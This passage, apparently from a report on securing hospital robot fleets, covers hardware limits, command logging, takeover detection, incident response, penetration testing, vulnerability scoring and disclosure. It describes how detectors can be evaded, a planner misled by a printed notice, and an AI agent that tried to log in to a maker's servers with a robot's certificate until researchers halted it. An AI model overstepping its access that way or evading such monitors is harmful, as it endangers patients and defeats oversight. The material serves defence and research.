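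The researchers tried one randomly chosen scenario for each filter on a real Unitree G1, using only its upper body and a stationary obstacle. The failures from the simulation recurred with all seven filters. In the SSA test, the arm reached its target without contact when it went there directly, but hit the obstacle when it carried out the extra task first. The failures therefore aren't just a product of the simulator, though one scenario per filter gives little indication of how often they would happen.

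The study also assumes that the attacker knows the filter, its settings, the positions of the obstacles and the task the robot is about to perform. In a busy ward, a moved chair could spoil the plan. The tests left out the errors a robot makes in locating itself and its surroundings, and these errors could help or hinder an attack. According to the team, makers don't yet include these filters in the standard configuration of their humanoids.

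The simplest precaution is to stop users from adding tasks to a schedule the robot has already accepted. In the example fleet, robot 12 would finish its delivery before taking another order, and an urgent request would go to one of the other 49 robots. A hospital with a single humanoid would have to make people wait. A filter that looked several steps ahead would deal with the cause, but Bao and colleagues consider building one with reliable guarantees an open research problem.

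### What hardware can limit

Physical limits still hold when an intruder controls all the software. The maker can choose gears and motors that can't drive the robot faster than 1.5 metres a second on a level floor. Downhill, a separate speed sensor wired to the contactors can cut the power if the robot exceeds that speed. With a 1-second timer and brakes that clamp when they lose power, the robot will travel no more than about 2.1 metres on a level floor after someone presses the button. This figure holds only while the brakes are in good condition and the load is within its limit.

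Even at a limited speed, a robot can press someone against a wall, so the maker also has to limit its force. One way is to use a clutch that slips at 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15-kilogram box. The limit can't be much lower, because a 100-kilogram robot needs about 80 newtons to climb a ramp that rises 1 metre in 12, plus some more to overcome friction and start moving. The clutch limits how hard the motors can push, but the force of the first impact depends mainly on the robot's speed and weight.

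Walls, locked doors and fixed stops in an arm's joints limit where a robot can reach. The light curtain in the Siemens cell only detects a robot that crosses it. The resulting stop command goes to the robot's own computer, and the team relies on programmed routes and speeds to keep the robot from approaching the boundary too fast. A compromised G1 could ignore the stop command and the programmed routes and speeds, and walk out. A strong enough fence would stop it, but the fence should stand further from people than the robot could reach by falling over it.

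A robot within all these hardware limits could still take medicine to the wrong ward or film a patient. The limits also can't adjust to circumstances as software can. Gears that allow only 0.5 metres a second would reduce the stopping distance with a 1-second timer to about 0.6 metres, but the robot would need two minutes instead of 40 seconds to travel a 60-metre corridor. The hospital could order slow robots for the wards and use the faster ones in service corridors where patients don't walk.

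## Recording commands, detecting a takeover and recovering from it

To catch a delivery to the wrong ward, the hospital has to compare what the robot did with what an authorised person ordered, so it needs a record of both.

### What to record for each command

Suppose a nurse sends robot 12 to ward 4, but it delivers the box to ward 5. A log containing only "order accepted, delivery complete" doesn't help explain why. The hospital needs at least these seven log entries.

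| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Source | AI planner, acting on order 418 | Which program or device sent the command |
| Identity | Nurse's account, valid signature, role permits deliveries | Whose authority the robot relied on |
| Channel | Hospital server, over Wi-Fi | Which way in to examine |
| Time | 14:02:07 by the robot's clock, 14:02:08 by the server's | What happened first |
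| AI model's input and plan | Picture of a printed notice; destination changed to ward 5 | Why the plan changed |
| Movement | Route, speeds, box opened at 14:09 | Whether the robot followed the plan |
| Software versions | Firmware, AI model and settings, each with a digital fingerprint | Whether someone had altered them |

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. In this example, the picture of the notice explains the wrong delivery. Without it, an investigator would see a valid order and might suspect the nurse. The log should include refused commands too, because repeated refusals may be the first sign that someone is trying to get in.

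*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes fitting every robot with an "ethical black box" modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would time-stamp and store sensor readings, motor commands, joint positions and the AI's decisions. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) presents a draft standard and suggests that the same data could help a robot answer a user who asks why it just did something. Both papers mainly concern accidents, so a buyer should check that a recorder also stores who sent each command and through which channel.

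Such recorders overwrite their oldest data. An aircraft's recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours and a car's holds as little as 30 seconds, so if a hospital heard on Monday about a movement on Friday night, either type would already have overwritten the record of it. Command records are small enough to keep much longer. If each robot in the example fleet receives 2,000 commands a day and each record takes up 2 kilobytes, the fleet produces 200 megabytes a day, or 73 gigabytes a year. Continuous video from every robot, at 2 megabits a second each, would fill about 1 terabyte a day.

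Recording also puts a load on the robot. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) warns that too much logging can slow a robot down, while too little leaves the record incomplete and may cause false alarms. According to *ros2probe* (2026), the standard ROS 2 recording tools join the robot's network as extra participants, which adds traffic and disturbs the system they are measuring. The paper presents a tool that observes the messages from outside instead. A maker should therefore test the robot with recording switched on, since that is how the hospital will use it.

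### Protecting the record, and the people in it

An intruder with root access can alter the robot's own log, so the robot should send each record straight to a separate server, where the robot can add entries but can't change or delete them. Numbering the records reveals gaps, although a gap may only mean that the robot lost its connection, for example in a lift without Wi-Fi.

The server needs protection as well. Each record can include the fingerprint of the one before it, so that altering an old record breaks the link to the next. An intruder who controlled the server could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change. But if an outside firm received the latest fingerprint every hour and kept it, the intruder could rewrite only the past hour's records without creating a mismatch with the firm's copy.

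These measures prove that nobody changed a record after the robot sent it, but a compromised robot can send false records. Its log is good evidence up to the break-in and doubtful afterwards. An investigator should compare it with records the intruder probably couldn't reach, such as those of the hospital's router, lifts and automatic doors. If robot 12's log shows it on its charger at 3:02 and the lift's log shows it travelling to ward 4 at that minute, one of the records is wrong.

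Sound and pictures can explain attacks made through speech and signs, but keeping them means storing patients' conversations and sometimes pictures of them undressed. An intruder could also steal these recordings. Even the plain command log shows when each nurse was working and how long she took, so a manager could use it to monitor staff.

As a compromise, the hospital could keep 30 seconds of sound and video only when the planner changes a destination, opens a box unexpectedly or rejects an order. With 20 such clips a day, each robot would store 10 minutes instead of 24 hours. The hospital could encrypt the clips, require two people to unlock them and delete them after a month. It would have no footage of an attack that nobody noticed for six weeks, or of an intruder who only watched through the camera. These losses matter, but continuous recording would harm every patient's privacy to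 help with rare investigations.

### Signs of a takeover

| What the monitor looks for | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar sender | A new account, device or network address | A stolen phone or a misled AI planner |
| Unusual network traffic | Floods of messages, new destinations, a computer inserted between operator and robot | One well-formed order |
| Movement with no matching command | Live driving by an outsider, a hidden schedule | An order sent with a stolen login |
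| Disagreement with an independent sensor | False position reports from a compromised robot | A wrong order that the robot carries out faithfully |

Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, tested the first two approaches on a small wheeled robot running ROS 2 without encryption. When they flooded its network connection with messages, the robot stopped repeatedly or strayed from its path, and a simple count of the traffic exposed the attack. They then placed a computer between the controller and the robot and used it to alter the driving commands. This hardly changed delay variation or message loss, two common measures of network quality.

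The team detected this attack by having the controller add small random delays to its commands. The delays follow a known statistical pattern, which the attacker's computer distorts when it intercepts and resends the messages. The robot measured the pattern over five seconds and detected all 20 attacks, with a false alarm in one of 20 legitimate runs. A separate check for unfamiliar pairings of network addresses caught ten out of ten attacks within seconds.

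The paper calls this "complete detection accuracy", but 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 86%. One false alarm in 20 is a more serious problem. If that rate applied to every five-second period, a robot in constant use would raise 36 false alarms an hour. The method also can't detect an intruder who has taken over the legitimate controller, because the commands would have the right delays.

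A monitor that learns what is normal by observing a robot's traffic can learn to accept unwanted transmissions. If it had learned from a Unitree G1's first week of use, it would have accepted the undisclosed transmissions that Mayoral-Vilches found, because they were there from the start. The hospital should ask the maker for a list of expected connections and investigate any others before the monitor starts learning.

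To match movements with commands, the hospital's server has to log its own orders as well as the nurses'. Otherwise, every trip to the charger would look like an intrusion. The comparison also has to allow for some deviation, since a robot may leave its planned route to let a bed pass.

### Checking the robot from outside

A compromised robot may report normal movements while making different ones. In *ViSTR-GP*, Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues (2025) simulated this on a real factory arm. They replayed joint readings from a normal job while the arm moved 0.2 to 5 centimetres lower than it should have. Software estimated the joint angles from footage taken by an overhead camera, which the arm's controller could not influence, and compared them with the reported angles. Even for the smallest deviations, alarms started almost immediately after the attack began and were frequent.

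The researchers set the threshold so that 0.5% of normal video frames would trigger an alarm. At 30 frames a second, that is about nine false alarms a minute. A factory could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so this would prevent fewer false alarms than if the errors were independent. The team tested one arm repeating one job. The method might suit an arm that sorts medicines in the hospital's pharmacy, but it can't be applied directly to a robot that takes a different route each time.

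A cheaper check is to listen to the robot move. In *WaveVerif*, Erdogan, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) placed a phone or microphone within a metre of a small desktop arm and trained software to recognise seven types of movement. Overall accuracy in the basic test was 80% to 85%, depending on the software. It recognised simple horizontal movements at least 95% of the time, but one combined movement only 55% to 61% of the time. The tests measured how well the software told movements apart when no intruder was trying to deceive it. If the hospital raised an alarm whenever sound and command disagreed, 85% accuracy would mean about 300 false alarms a day for a robot making 2,000 movements a day, and corridor noise would probably add more.

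Measurements of motor power can also be compared with reported motion. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) added artificial attacks to recordings from a surgical robot, then compared motor force with reported motion. This exposed false position reports but couldn't expose altered motor commands, because the arm did move as the motors drove it. Comparing the ordered position with the reported one caught the altered commands once they had moved the instrument's tip by about half a millimetre.

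A trained model was even better at ranking suspicious moments. When an attack suddenly shifted the reported position by 0.14 millimetres, the model had a 90% chance of scoring the altered moment higher than a normal one. A gradual shift had to reach 1.3 millimetres for the same chance, which is more than the 1 millimetre the researchers consider clinically acceptable. However, they found no workable alarm threshold for any of their three attack patterns within the false-alarm limits their data allowed them to test. The monitor makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would interrupt the surgeon about 16 times an hour.

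High published detection rates can also depend on the type of attack. Sabouri cites a detector that recognised 99% of attacks on the communications of replica army robots. The same survey cites an experiment over a link between the United States and Japan in which altered signals changed the robot's movement while everything the operator received looked normal. A detector that uses only the signals the operator receives could not detect this attack.

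Few realistic attacks are available for training and testing detectors. *Securing Swarms* (2025) attributes the scarcity of research on ROS 2 intrusion detection partly to a lack of recorded attacks. Surve and colleagues found no major publicly documented attack on a humanoid. Researchers therefore usually stage their own attacks, and a detector trained on these may learn the habits of the people who staged them.

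### One hostile command among 3,000 alarms

The 50 robots in the example fleet receive a total of 100,000 commands a day. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate commands raises 100 false alarms a day, or about 3,000 a month. If an intruder sends one hostile command a month and the detector always catches it, about one alarm in 3,000 is real.

Checking each alarm for five minutes would take more than eight hours a day, including weekends, and the person checking could work for months without finding an attack. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than one command in three million.

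Requiring two monitors to agree cuts false alarms sharply. Suppose the hospital investigates only if a second monitor, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, also raises an alarm. If the two make unrelated mistakes, 100 false alarms a day fall to about one. But a weak Wi-Fi signal can set off both monitors by disturbing the timing of messages and making a robot stop in an odd place. If that causes a fifth of the false alarms, about 20 a day remain.

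Requiring both monitors to agree also misses more attacks. If each monitor independently catches 90% of attacks, only 81% will trigger both. Alerting staff when either monitor raises an alarm would catch 99%, but staff would again get all of the first monitor's false alarms, plus the second's.

Combining monitors doesn't help if the attack looks normal on every monitor, as might an order sent from a nurse's stolen phone at the usual time to a usual ward. Attackers who know how the signals relate may also evade several monitors at once. One check that Zhang and colleagues tested compares two position readings that normally change together. An attacker could evade it by altering both in proportion. An estimate within 10% of the right proportion was enough, and the attacker could work one out from public data.

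When alarms occur, and on which robots, can be more informative than how many there are. If a fleet of fifty robots produces a hundred false alarms a day, each robot averages two, so ten within a minute on one robot would deserve immediate attention. Looking for such clusters helps to detect an outsider controlling a robot in real time, but not one who activates it with a single command.

The hospital can also make false alarms less disruptive. For a doubtful delivery, the robot could wait while staff confirm the destination from the ward's desk instead of the phone that sent the order. Staff can tolerate a hundred such questions a day, spread over the wards, but a hundred emergency stops would make them switch the detector off.

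### What to do after a credible alarm

If the evidence points to an intruder, the hospital should take the following steps in order. Different people can work on several steps at once, but nobody should delay the first step to complete a later one.

1. Make people safe. Staff move patients away and stop the robot with a control that doesn't depend on its main computer.
2. Cut the command channels. Disconnecting Wi-Fi isn't enough if the robot also has Bluetooth, a mobile phone connection or a support tunnel. If nobody can switch off its radios, staff can move it to a room that blocks radio signals.
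3. Preserve evidence before restarting. Someone photographs the screen and lamps, notes the time, and asks the maker and the network team to keep their logs before the systems delete them automatically.
4. Revoke credentials. An administrator uses a clean computer to replace passwords, keys and certificates, and also ends open sessions.
5. Check the rest of the fleet. The team looks for the same sender, the same unexpected connections and altered software on the other 49 robots, starting with those that were near robot 12.
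6. Restore known-good software and models. A technician closes the way in and reinstalls everything that could have been altered, including the AI planner's memory, maps and speed limits.
7. Inform those affected. Patients need to know if someone may have watched them, and the maker and other customers need to know about the flaw. The law may set a deadline for reporting.

Rushing the fourth step can destroy evidence. For example, an administrator who deletes the suspicious account may also delete its login history. Suspending the account keeps the intruder out and preserves the history.

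The hospital should warn people in immediate danger without waiting for the last step. If the intruder came through the maker's servers, other hospitals may be under attack too, so calling the maker early is worthwhile even with incomplete facts.

A backup made yesterday may already contain the intruder's changes. The technician should use software the maker has signed and compare its fingerprints with a list kept away from the robots. The maker can't supply clean copies of the hospital's settings and maps, so the hospital needs its own, preferably from before the earliest suspicious event.

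Restoring only the main computer may leave an altered sensor in place. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) studied malicious software in lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The systems it tested stopped when the sensor's data disappeared, but accepted altered distances that looked plausible. The paper recommends protecting and verifying the sensor's software first and treating comparisons between sensors as a secondary defence. A technician who can't verify the software in robot 12's lidar should replace the sensor. The robot should make several test deliveries with an empty box before it returns to the wards.

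### Switching off at once, or keeping the memory

A running computer's working memory holds evidence that may exist nowhere else, including the programs in use, open connections and encryption keys. An intruder's program may run only in memory and leave no file. Switching off or restarting the computer erases this evidence, and restarting can also relaunch planted software. *Volatile memory forensics for the Robot Operating System* (2018) describes memory as a source of evidence separate from stored files and network records, and expresses hope for response teams that specialise in robots.

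A robot with separate power for its motors and computer largely avoids the conflict. The stop button cuts power to the wheels, the staff block the radios, and the computer stays on until a specialist arrives. Copying 16 gigabytes of memory at 100 megabytes a second takes less than three minutes. Preparation takes longer, because the specialist needs a suitable tool and enough access to the robot to run it. Some makers don't give owners that access. Running the tool also changes a small part of the memory, and an intruder with root access may interfere with the copy.

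If one switch controls everything and the robot is still dangerous, the staff should switch it off and accept losing what is in its memory. The decision is harder when the robot is safely stopped but can't be isolated, because the intruder could still use its cameras or attack other robots while the staff wait. The hospital could decide to wait at most 15 minutes in an empty storeroom and not at all beside patients. It should write this rule down before an incident, because a porter can't be expected to judge the value of computer memory while a robot is blocking a corridor.

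### Finding the route and finding the person

An investigator traces the access route by working backwards from the movement. The planner sent the motor command to carry out an order from the server, which had accepted a login from a particular account and internet address. Each step leaves a record, and the hospital or the maker holds most of these records. The investigator can test the result by trying the same route on an isolated robot.

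Tracing a command beyond those records is less reliable. An internet address may belong to a hotel, a service that hides its users' locations, or another victim's computer. The earlier break-in at the toy maker Energize Lab came through the website of a Pakistani college, but that doesn't implicate anyone at the college. Similarly, an account record that names a nurse shows only that someone used her login, and she may have been asleep at home at the time.

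To link a device to the person who used it, investigators usually need evidence from outside the robot, such as security camera footage, payment records or a seized phone. The police may have to request records from internet companies in several countries, and some companies will have deleted them by then. An intruder can also leave false clues by copying another group's tools or using an internet address in a country that people already suspect.

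After a Bluetooth attack, door records and cameras can show who was nearby, but that may still leave dozens of visitors, any of whom could have used a phone in their pocket to carry out the attack.

The hospital's report should therefore separate what is established from what is suspected or unknown. It might say that the logs establish that a nurse's account sent the order, that a login from an unfamiliar device suggests somebody had stolen her password, and that the person responsible is unknown. The hospital can block the intruder's way in and get its robots working again without knowing who did it. Accusing the nurse because her account appears in the log could punish the victim of the theft and leave the intruder free to try another password.

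## Testing a robot for ways in, and reporting what is found

A hospital can pay security specialists to try to take control of its robots and find ways in before an intruder does. Independent researchers found most of the flaws described so far by doing the same kind of work without a contract.

### What to agree before the test

The hospital can give permission to attack its own robots, but not the maker's servers or other customers' machines. A test of one robot can quickly reach both. In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published tests of three consumer robots, including a Hookii lawnmower. A password stored on the lawnmower let them into the maker's message broker, where they could list 267 connected lawnmowers and send commands to any of them. The contract should say what testers do if they find such a password. They could record it, stop there and tell the maker.

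The contract should also name the robots, the dates, the people who may halt the test, and what happens to any patient data the testers come across. If the maker won't let anyone test its servers, the hospital can ask for the maker's own test report, but it should record the servers as untested.

Testers need at least two robots, because with only one they couldn't discover that every robot has the same key, as in UniPwn. If they register the two robots to different customer accounts, they can also check, without involving a stranger, whether one customer can command another's robot. The researcher tokay0 used two Shark vacuums of his own for this reason.

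### Trying each command channel

Testers start their list of channels with the maker's diagram, then add any others they find by opening the casing and by recording radio and network traffic during a start-up, an update and a support session. Hookii's lawnmower had a mobile phone modem that bypassed the owner's network, so a test confined to Wi-Fi would have missed it.

During these checks, a wheeled robot should stand on blocks with its wheels off the floor and its box empty. A legged robot is harder to restrain, because hanging it from a frame can set off the violent movements seen in the H1 videos. Disconnecting its leg motors is safer, and people should stay behind a barrier either way. Makers can try some attacks in simulation first. VicOne (2026), a security company, offers a free extension for Nvidia's robot simulator that shows whether a robot model departs from its task under attack.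 But a simulation can't find a Bluetooth service that its builders didn't include.

| What the testers try | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Sending a command without logging in | The robot refuses and records the attempt |
| Changing a setting from a nurse's account | The robot refuses because of her role |
| Using another customer's account | The server refuses, even with the right serial number |
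| Sending yesterday's valid order again | The robot refuses it as old |
| Entering overlong or unusual text | The robot rejects it or treats it as plain text, and no program crashes |
| Offering altered or outdated firmware | The robot doesn't install it |
| Speaking an order as a stranger, or showing the camera a written one | The destination stays the same and the box stays shut |

Seven attempts on each of eight channels make at most 56 checks, because some attempts don't apply to every channel. At half an hour each, the checks take up to 28 hours, or three and a half working days.

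The hospital should also give the testers control of one minor program, such as the one that runs the camera, and ask how far they can get from there. If someone later finds a new way into that program, the hospital would already know whether the intruder could reach the motors.

### Pressing stop during a simulated takeover

For this trial, a tester with root access runs a program that keeps ordering the robot forward and ignores any stop command sent through software. The testers make the first attempts with the robot on blocks. They then let it drive slowly down an empty corridor with a soft barrier at the end, and a second person presses the button on the casing. If the robot stops, they repeat the trial at full speed.

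A robot from the example fleet with a 0.3-second delay should stop within about 1 metre from full speed. If it takes 2 metres, the delay is longer than the maker stated or the brakes are weak. The robot must also stay still while the program keeps sending commands, and must not start moving when someone releases the button. The testers should also try the stop in the app. It will probably fail, in which case the staff should learn not to rely on it during a takeover.

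The safety controller needs a separate check. A GCVE entry (2020) describes a controller from the company SICK with a default login that lets someone disable safety features. On such a machine, the emergency stop button could pass every test and still stop working after an intruder logs in.

Thirty successful stops in a row rule out a failure rate above about 10%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 stops. Few hospitals will run that many tests, so an engineer should also trace the wiring from the button to the contactors and confirm that the circuit works with the main computer disconnected.

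### What counts as a pass

Testers may report "no flaws found" only because they ran out of time. The hospital therefore needs a record of each attempt, its result and the firmware version, with anything the testers couldn't try marked as untested. No outsider should ever be able to move the robot, change its software or prevent it from stopping. The hospital might tolerate a smaller fault for a while, such as a robot that reveals its battery level to anyone nearby.

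The test can also show whether the hospital's records are complete. If the testers sent 40 forbidden commands and the log shows only 31, the staff would have had no sign of the other nine, even if the robot refused them all.

After a repair, the testers should repeat the attack and look for other routes to the program it exploited. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two attacks on Unitree's Go2 that Laflamme found with Ruikai Peng. Both gave them root access through the program that runs the robot's custom actions. On firmware 1.1.7 they reached it by sending messages over the robot's middleware, and on 1.1.11 by altering actions stored in the phone app. Retesting only the first route would have missed the second. A passed test covers only the firmware version tested, because the next update may open a new route.

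### Scoring a robot from its documents

A buyer who can't test a robot might look for a published score. Surve and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel devised one for humanoids. They sorted 39 attacks and 35 defences from earlier research into seven layers.

| Layer | Attacks | Defences | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 5 | 5 | Tampering with the power supply |
| Sensing and perception | 5 | 5 | Laser pulses that create false obstacles |
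| Data processing | 4 | 4 | Small delays that make a balancing robot fall |
| Middleware | 4 | 4 | Sending old messages again |
| Decision-making | 11 | 7 | A poisoned AI model |
| Application | 5 | 5 | A control interface without a login |
| Social interface | 5 | 5 | Persuading people to trust the robot too much |

Calculating the score takes four steps. First, each attack gets a weight equal to its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both between 0 and 1. Second, attacks that don't apply to the robot are removed. Third, each defence gets a value for how well it can work against each attack, multiplied by how fully the robot implements it. The last step combines the defence values for each attack and averages the results across attacks, using the weights from the first step.

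Suppose an attack has a likelihood of 0.5 and an impact of 0.8, so its weight is 0.4. A login check against it has a value of 0.75, but the maker has only half implemented the check, so it counts for 0.375. A monitor with a value of 0.5, also half implemented, counts for 0.25. Together they give a protection of 1 − (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.25), or about 0.53. If the only other attack has a weight of 0.1 and a protection of 0.9, the robot's score is (0.4 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 0.5, or about 60%.

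| Robot | Score | Strongest layer | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, from Agility Robotics | 79.5% ± 3.2 | Decision-making | An AI that games its goals; interference with timing |
| G1 EDU, from Unitree | 48.9% ± 4.1 | Application | Unauthorised use of control interfaces; tampering while running; attacks on the AI model |
| Pepper, from SoftBank | 39.9% ± 2.8 | Application | Old messages sent again; flooding; memory errors |

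The G1 EDU's first weakness seems to belong to its highest-scoring layer. This can happen because a layer's score measures how much its defences help against all 39 attacks, not how well the layer itself resists attack. A maker could easily mislead people by quoting such a score.

The researchers assessed the three robots from public datasheets, official documents and an assumed typical use, without attacking them. They could therefore credit a robot for encrypted Bluetooth listed on its datasheet even if every unit had the same key. The margins of error come from 1,000 recalculations in which the inputs varied randomly by up to 25%, so they allow for imprecise judgements but not for a defence that doesn't work.

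The formula also assumes that defences fail independently. Ten weak defences that each stop 10% of attempts would count as 65% protection, although an intruder with root access might switch off all ten at once.

Surve and colleagues warn that a simple robot may outscore a capable one because it lacks the parts that attackers target, so the three scores are not a ranking. The list of attacks is more useful to a buyer than the percentage. A hospital could send the list to the robot's maker and ask which defence covers each attack, then have testers check the answers that matter most.

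### Severity scores and physical harm

Flaws usually get a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and higher scores are "critical". VulnCheck gives UniBLEed a 7.7. According to its entry, the attack is difficult and the attacker has to be nearby, but the attacker needs no account or help from a user. The attacker can read and change everything on the robot and disable it.

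UniPwn also gave a nearby attacker full control, but the shared key made the attack much easier. Changing only the difficulty in VulnCheck's entry raises the score to 8.7. This figure illustrates the formula and is not UniPwn's official score.

VulnCheck's entry also rates the effect on other systems as none, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that Laflamme passed from one robot to another. The entry doesn't mention injury either. The current version of CVSS has an optional safety label, but it doesn't change the published score. An owner can raise the score by recalculating it for a particular workplace to include the danger to people, but this isn't done automatically.

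Without that step, the scores can be a poor guide to which robots might hurt someone. The flaw in Eiliko, a 230-gram toy, scores 9.8, while UniBLEed, a flaw in a walking humanoid, scores 7.7. That ranking makes sense for computer security, since anyone on the internet could reach the toy.

The three Vision 60 flaws show the same problem within one robot. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., all are rated "high", from the one that lets a second controller join unnoticed to the one that can shut the operator out. The score also stays the same wherever the robot is, although losing control matters far more on a staircase than in an empty yard.

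A hospital should therefore make its own assessment of each flaw by asking whether an attacker could use it to move the robot, how heavy and fast the robot is, who is usually nearby, and whether the stop button would still work. A flaw with a score of 6 that lets someone drive a robot on a ward deserves a faster repair than a flaw with a score of 9.8 that doesn't let anyone move anything.

### What a database of published flaws can show

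On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, released a free public database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, based on data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records assessed, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, and only eight describe flaws that require touching the hardware.

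The database has 255 records specific to robots. Of these, 167 (65.5%) are open to attack over a network with no login and no action by the user, and 127 (49.8%) have confirmed evidence of a fix. For AI software, the share with a fix is 90%.

Of the 255 robot records, 128 have no confirmed fix and 167 are open to attack without a login, so at least 40 must fall into both categories (128 + 167 − 255). The exact overlap is unknown, and some of these flaws may have an unconfirmed fix. The group also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but it presents this as its own analysis, not a count of demonstrated attacks.

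Researchers test robots they can afford and find interesting, so published flaws don't come from a random sample and don't show that two-thirds of all robots are open to strangers. Laflamme and Peng bought their Go2 with their own money, paid $400 for its controller and spent seven days testing it in Peng's home. Few people could do that with a surgical robot. A maker that invites reports may also collect more records than one that ignores them.

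A robot may have no recorded flaws only because nobody has examined it. Researchers at the security firm IOActive assessed over a dozen robots in 2017 and found nearly 50 flaws, according to the firm's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026). In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) criticised general databases for giving a biased picture of robot flaws, and started their own.

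According to the community's profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, its organisers are the researchers behind VicOne's robot laboratory. VicOne sells robot security, so it also has a commercial interest in robots looking insecure. That is no reason to doubt the counts. An owner will learn more from looking up a specific model than from the overall percentages.

### Finding flaws with AI

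Azdoufal found the DJI Romo flaw while using an AI coding assistant, without planning to test anyone's security. Alias Robotics has gone further, using an AI agent called CAI to search for flaws and try them out. In the March 2026 tests, the agent started with only the name of each product, and the team reported 38 flaws in the three robots.

| Robot | Flaws | Confirmed by a test | Inferred or untried |
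|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 9 | Root access without a login; a password shared by the fleet | Moving other owners' lawnmowers |
| Hypershell powered exoskeleton, worn on the legs | 12 | Bluetooth connection without authentication; access to owners' details | Two flaws seen only in the app's code; a possible reversal of motor settings |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | 16 commands, including motor control; acceptance of unsigned firmware data | Switching off the suction while the robot is on a window |

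The paper says the agent found the flaws "in an automated manner", but people guided the work throughout and stepped in when it reached the makers' servers. It also says such findings would once have taken months, but in its own comparison, a separate human-led team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. The team puts CAI's speed advantage at three to five times, and says the durations are not controlled measurements.

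In an earlier experiment, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the agent on a G1's own computer. It listed the robot's live connections and drew up possible attacks on the maker's servers. The message broker rejected its attempt to log in anonymously. It then prepared to log in with the robot's own certificate, but the team did not carry out this step, for ethical reasons. The agent found several possible routes but did not break into any of the servers. The paper nevertheless lists "autonomous exploitation capability" among its findings. The agent also had an advantage because it was already running inside a robot that those servers trusted.

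Alias Robotics makes CAI, and both papers conclude that robots need AI-based defences, which the company also develops. This commercial interest matters little for a finding such as a missing login, which anyone with the same robot can check, but claims about speed and independence from humans deserve more caution. The G1 paper also needs careful reading because one of its tables lists the robot as having no built-in secrets, while the text describes keys built into the whole fleet.

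AI can also miss many bugs. In a test reported by Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic had its Claude models search software with 21 known past bugs, without hints, and they found 11. The software wasn't a robot's, but a hospital should expect similar misses and not treat a clean AI scan as a pass. The AI agent should work on an isolated network, with the robot restrained, because the agent may try a motor command or use a password it finds to log in to someone else's machine.

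### How Unitree handled two reports

| | UniPwn | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 20 September 2025 | 27 August 2026 |
| State of repairs that day | Flaws still in the firmware | Servers repaired in July, robot not yet |
| Firmware repair | "Most" fixes complete that month, no release named | Version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September 2026 |
| Bounty | None known | $6,700 or $5,000 |

The dates of the second repair come from Modern Robotics & A.I., which cites Laflamme. He says version 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks the attack, but he says he hasn't tested it. The version was released five days after he published, which may explain why The Hacker News could not verify a fix in August. Owners of a G1 EDU should install it and still ask for an independent test.

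Laflamme praised Unitree's security team for responding quickly. The company paid him a bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw. Modern Robotics & A.I. puts the total at $6,700, while other reports give $5,000, perhaps because they leave out part of the payment. DJI paid $30,000 after the Romo affair, but SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* notes that DJI didn't make clear which finding had earned the money, so the sums are hard to compare.

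On this evidence, Unitree did better in 2026. But the second attack was easier to deal with, because Unitree could block it on its servers. Two cases with different researchers are too few to show that the company has changed its practices.

### Publishing before a repair exists

A hospital whose testers find a flaw should first tell the maker privately. VicOne LAB R7's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls for a detailed technical description and a working demonstration. The hospital should also state the firmware version and whether the robot moved. If the maker doesn't answer, a public body can act as go-between. When a researcher found a flaw in Universal Robots' arms, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, she reported it through CISA and a US coordination centre, and TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* could name the version owners should install.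 When the Vision 60 notice was published, there was no repair to recommend.

Researchers disagree about how long to wait before publishing a flaw. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* sets a limit of 90 days and argues that makers and researchers must both act responsibly. Without a deadline, a maker can leave customers exposed for as long as it likes. SharkNinja had known about its flaw for 134 days when tokay0 published it, and the repair followed a week later. The timing suggests that publication helped, though it may not have caused the repair.

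The case against publishing is stronger for robots than for most software. An attacker can learn the method in an afternoon, while a maker may need weeks to check that new firmware doesn't make a humanoid fall over. Many owners will install the update late or never. In the meantime, the maker can't use its servers to block an attack that doesn't depend on them, such as UniPwn.

Keeping a flaw secret protects owners only until someone else finds it. Two teams got similar results on the Hypershell exoskeleton, one of them with an AI agent, so a second person who looks for a flaw may find it within hours. This favours shorter disclosure deadlines than researchers might have chosen a few years ago.

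Researchers can publish a warning about a flaw before they release the code for a working attack. In the warning, they can name the affected models and tell owners to switch off Bluetooth, isolate the robot or keep it away from people. The warning still gives attackers a hint, but owners can act on it at once. A hospital has little use for the attack code when it has no repair to test, and researchers should normally hold the code back until most owners have had time to update. If criminals are already using the flaw, researchers should publish the warning the same day, even if the 90 days haven't passed.

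## Laws, standards and import restrictions

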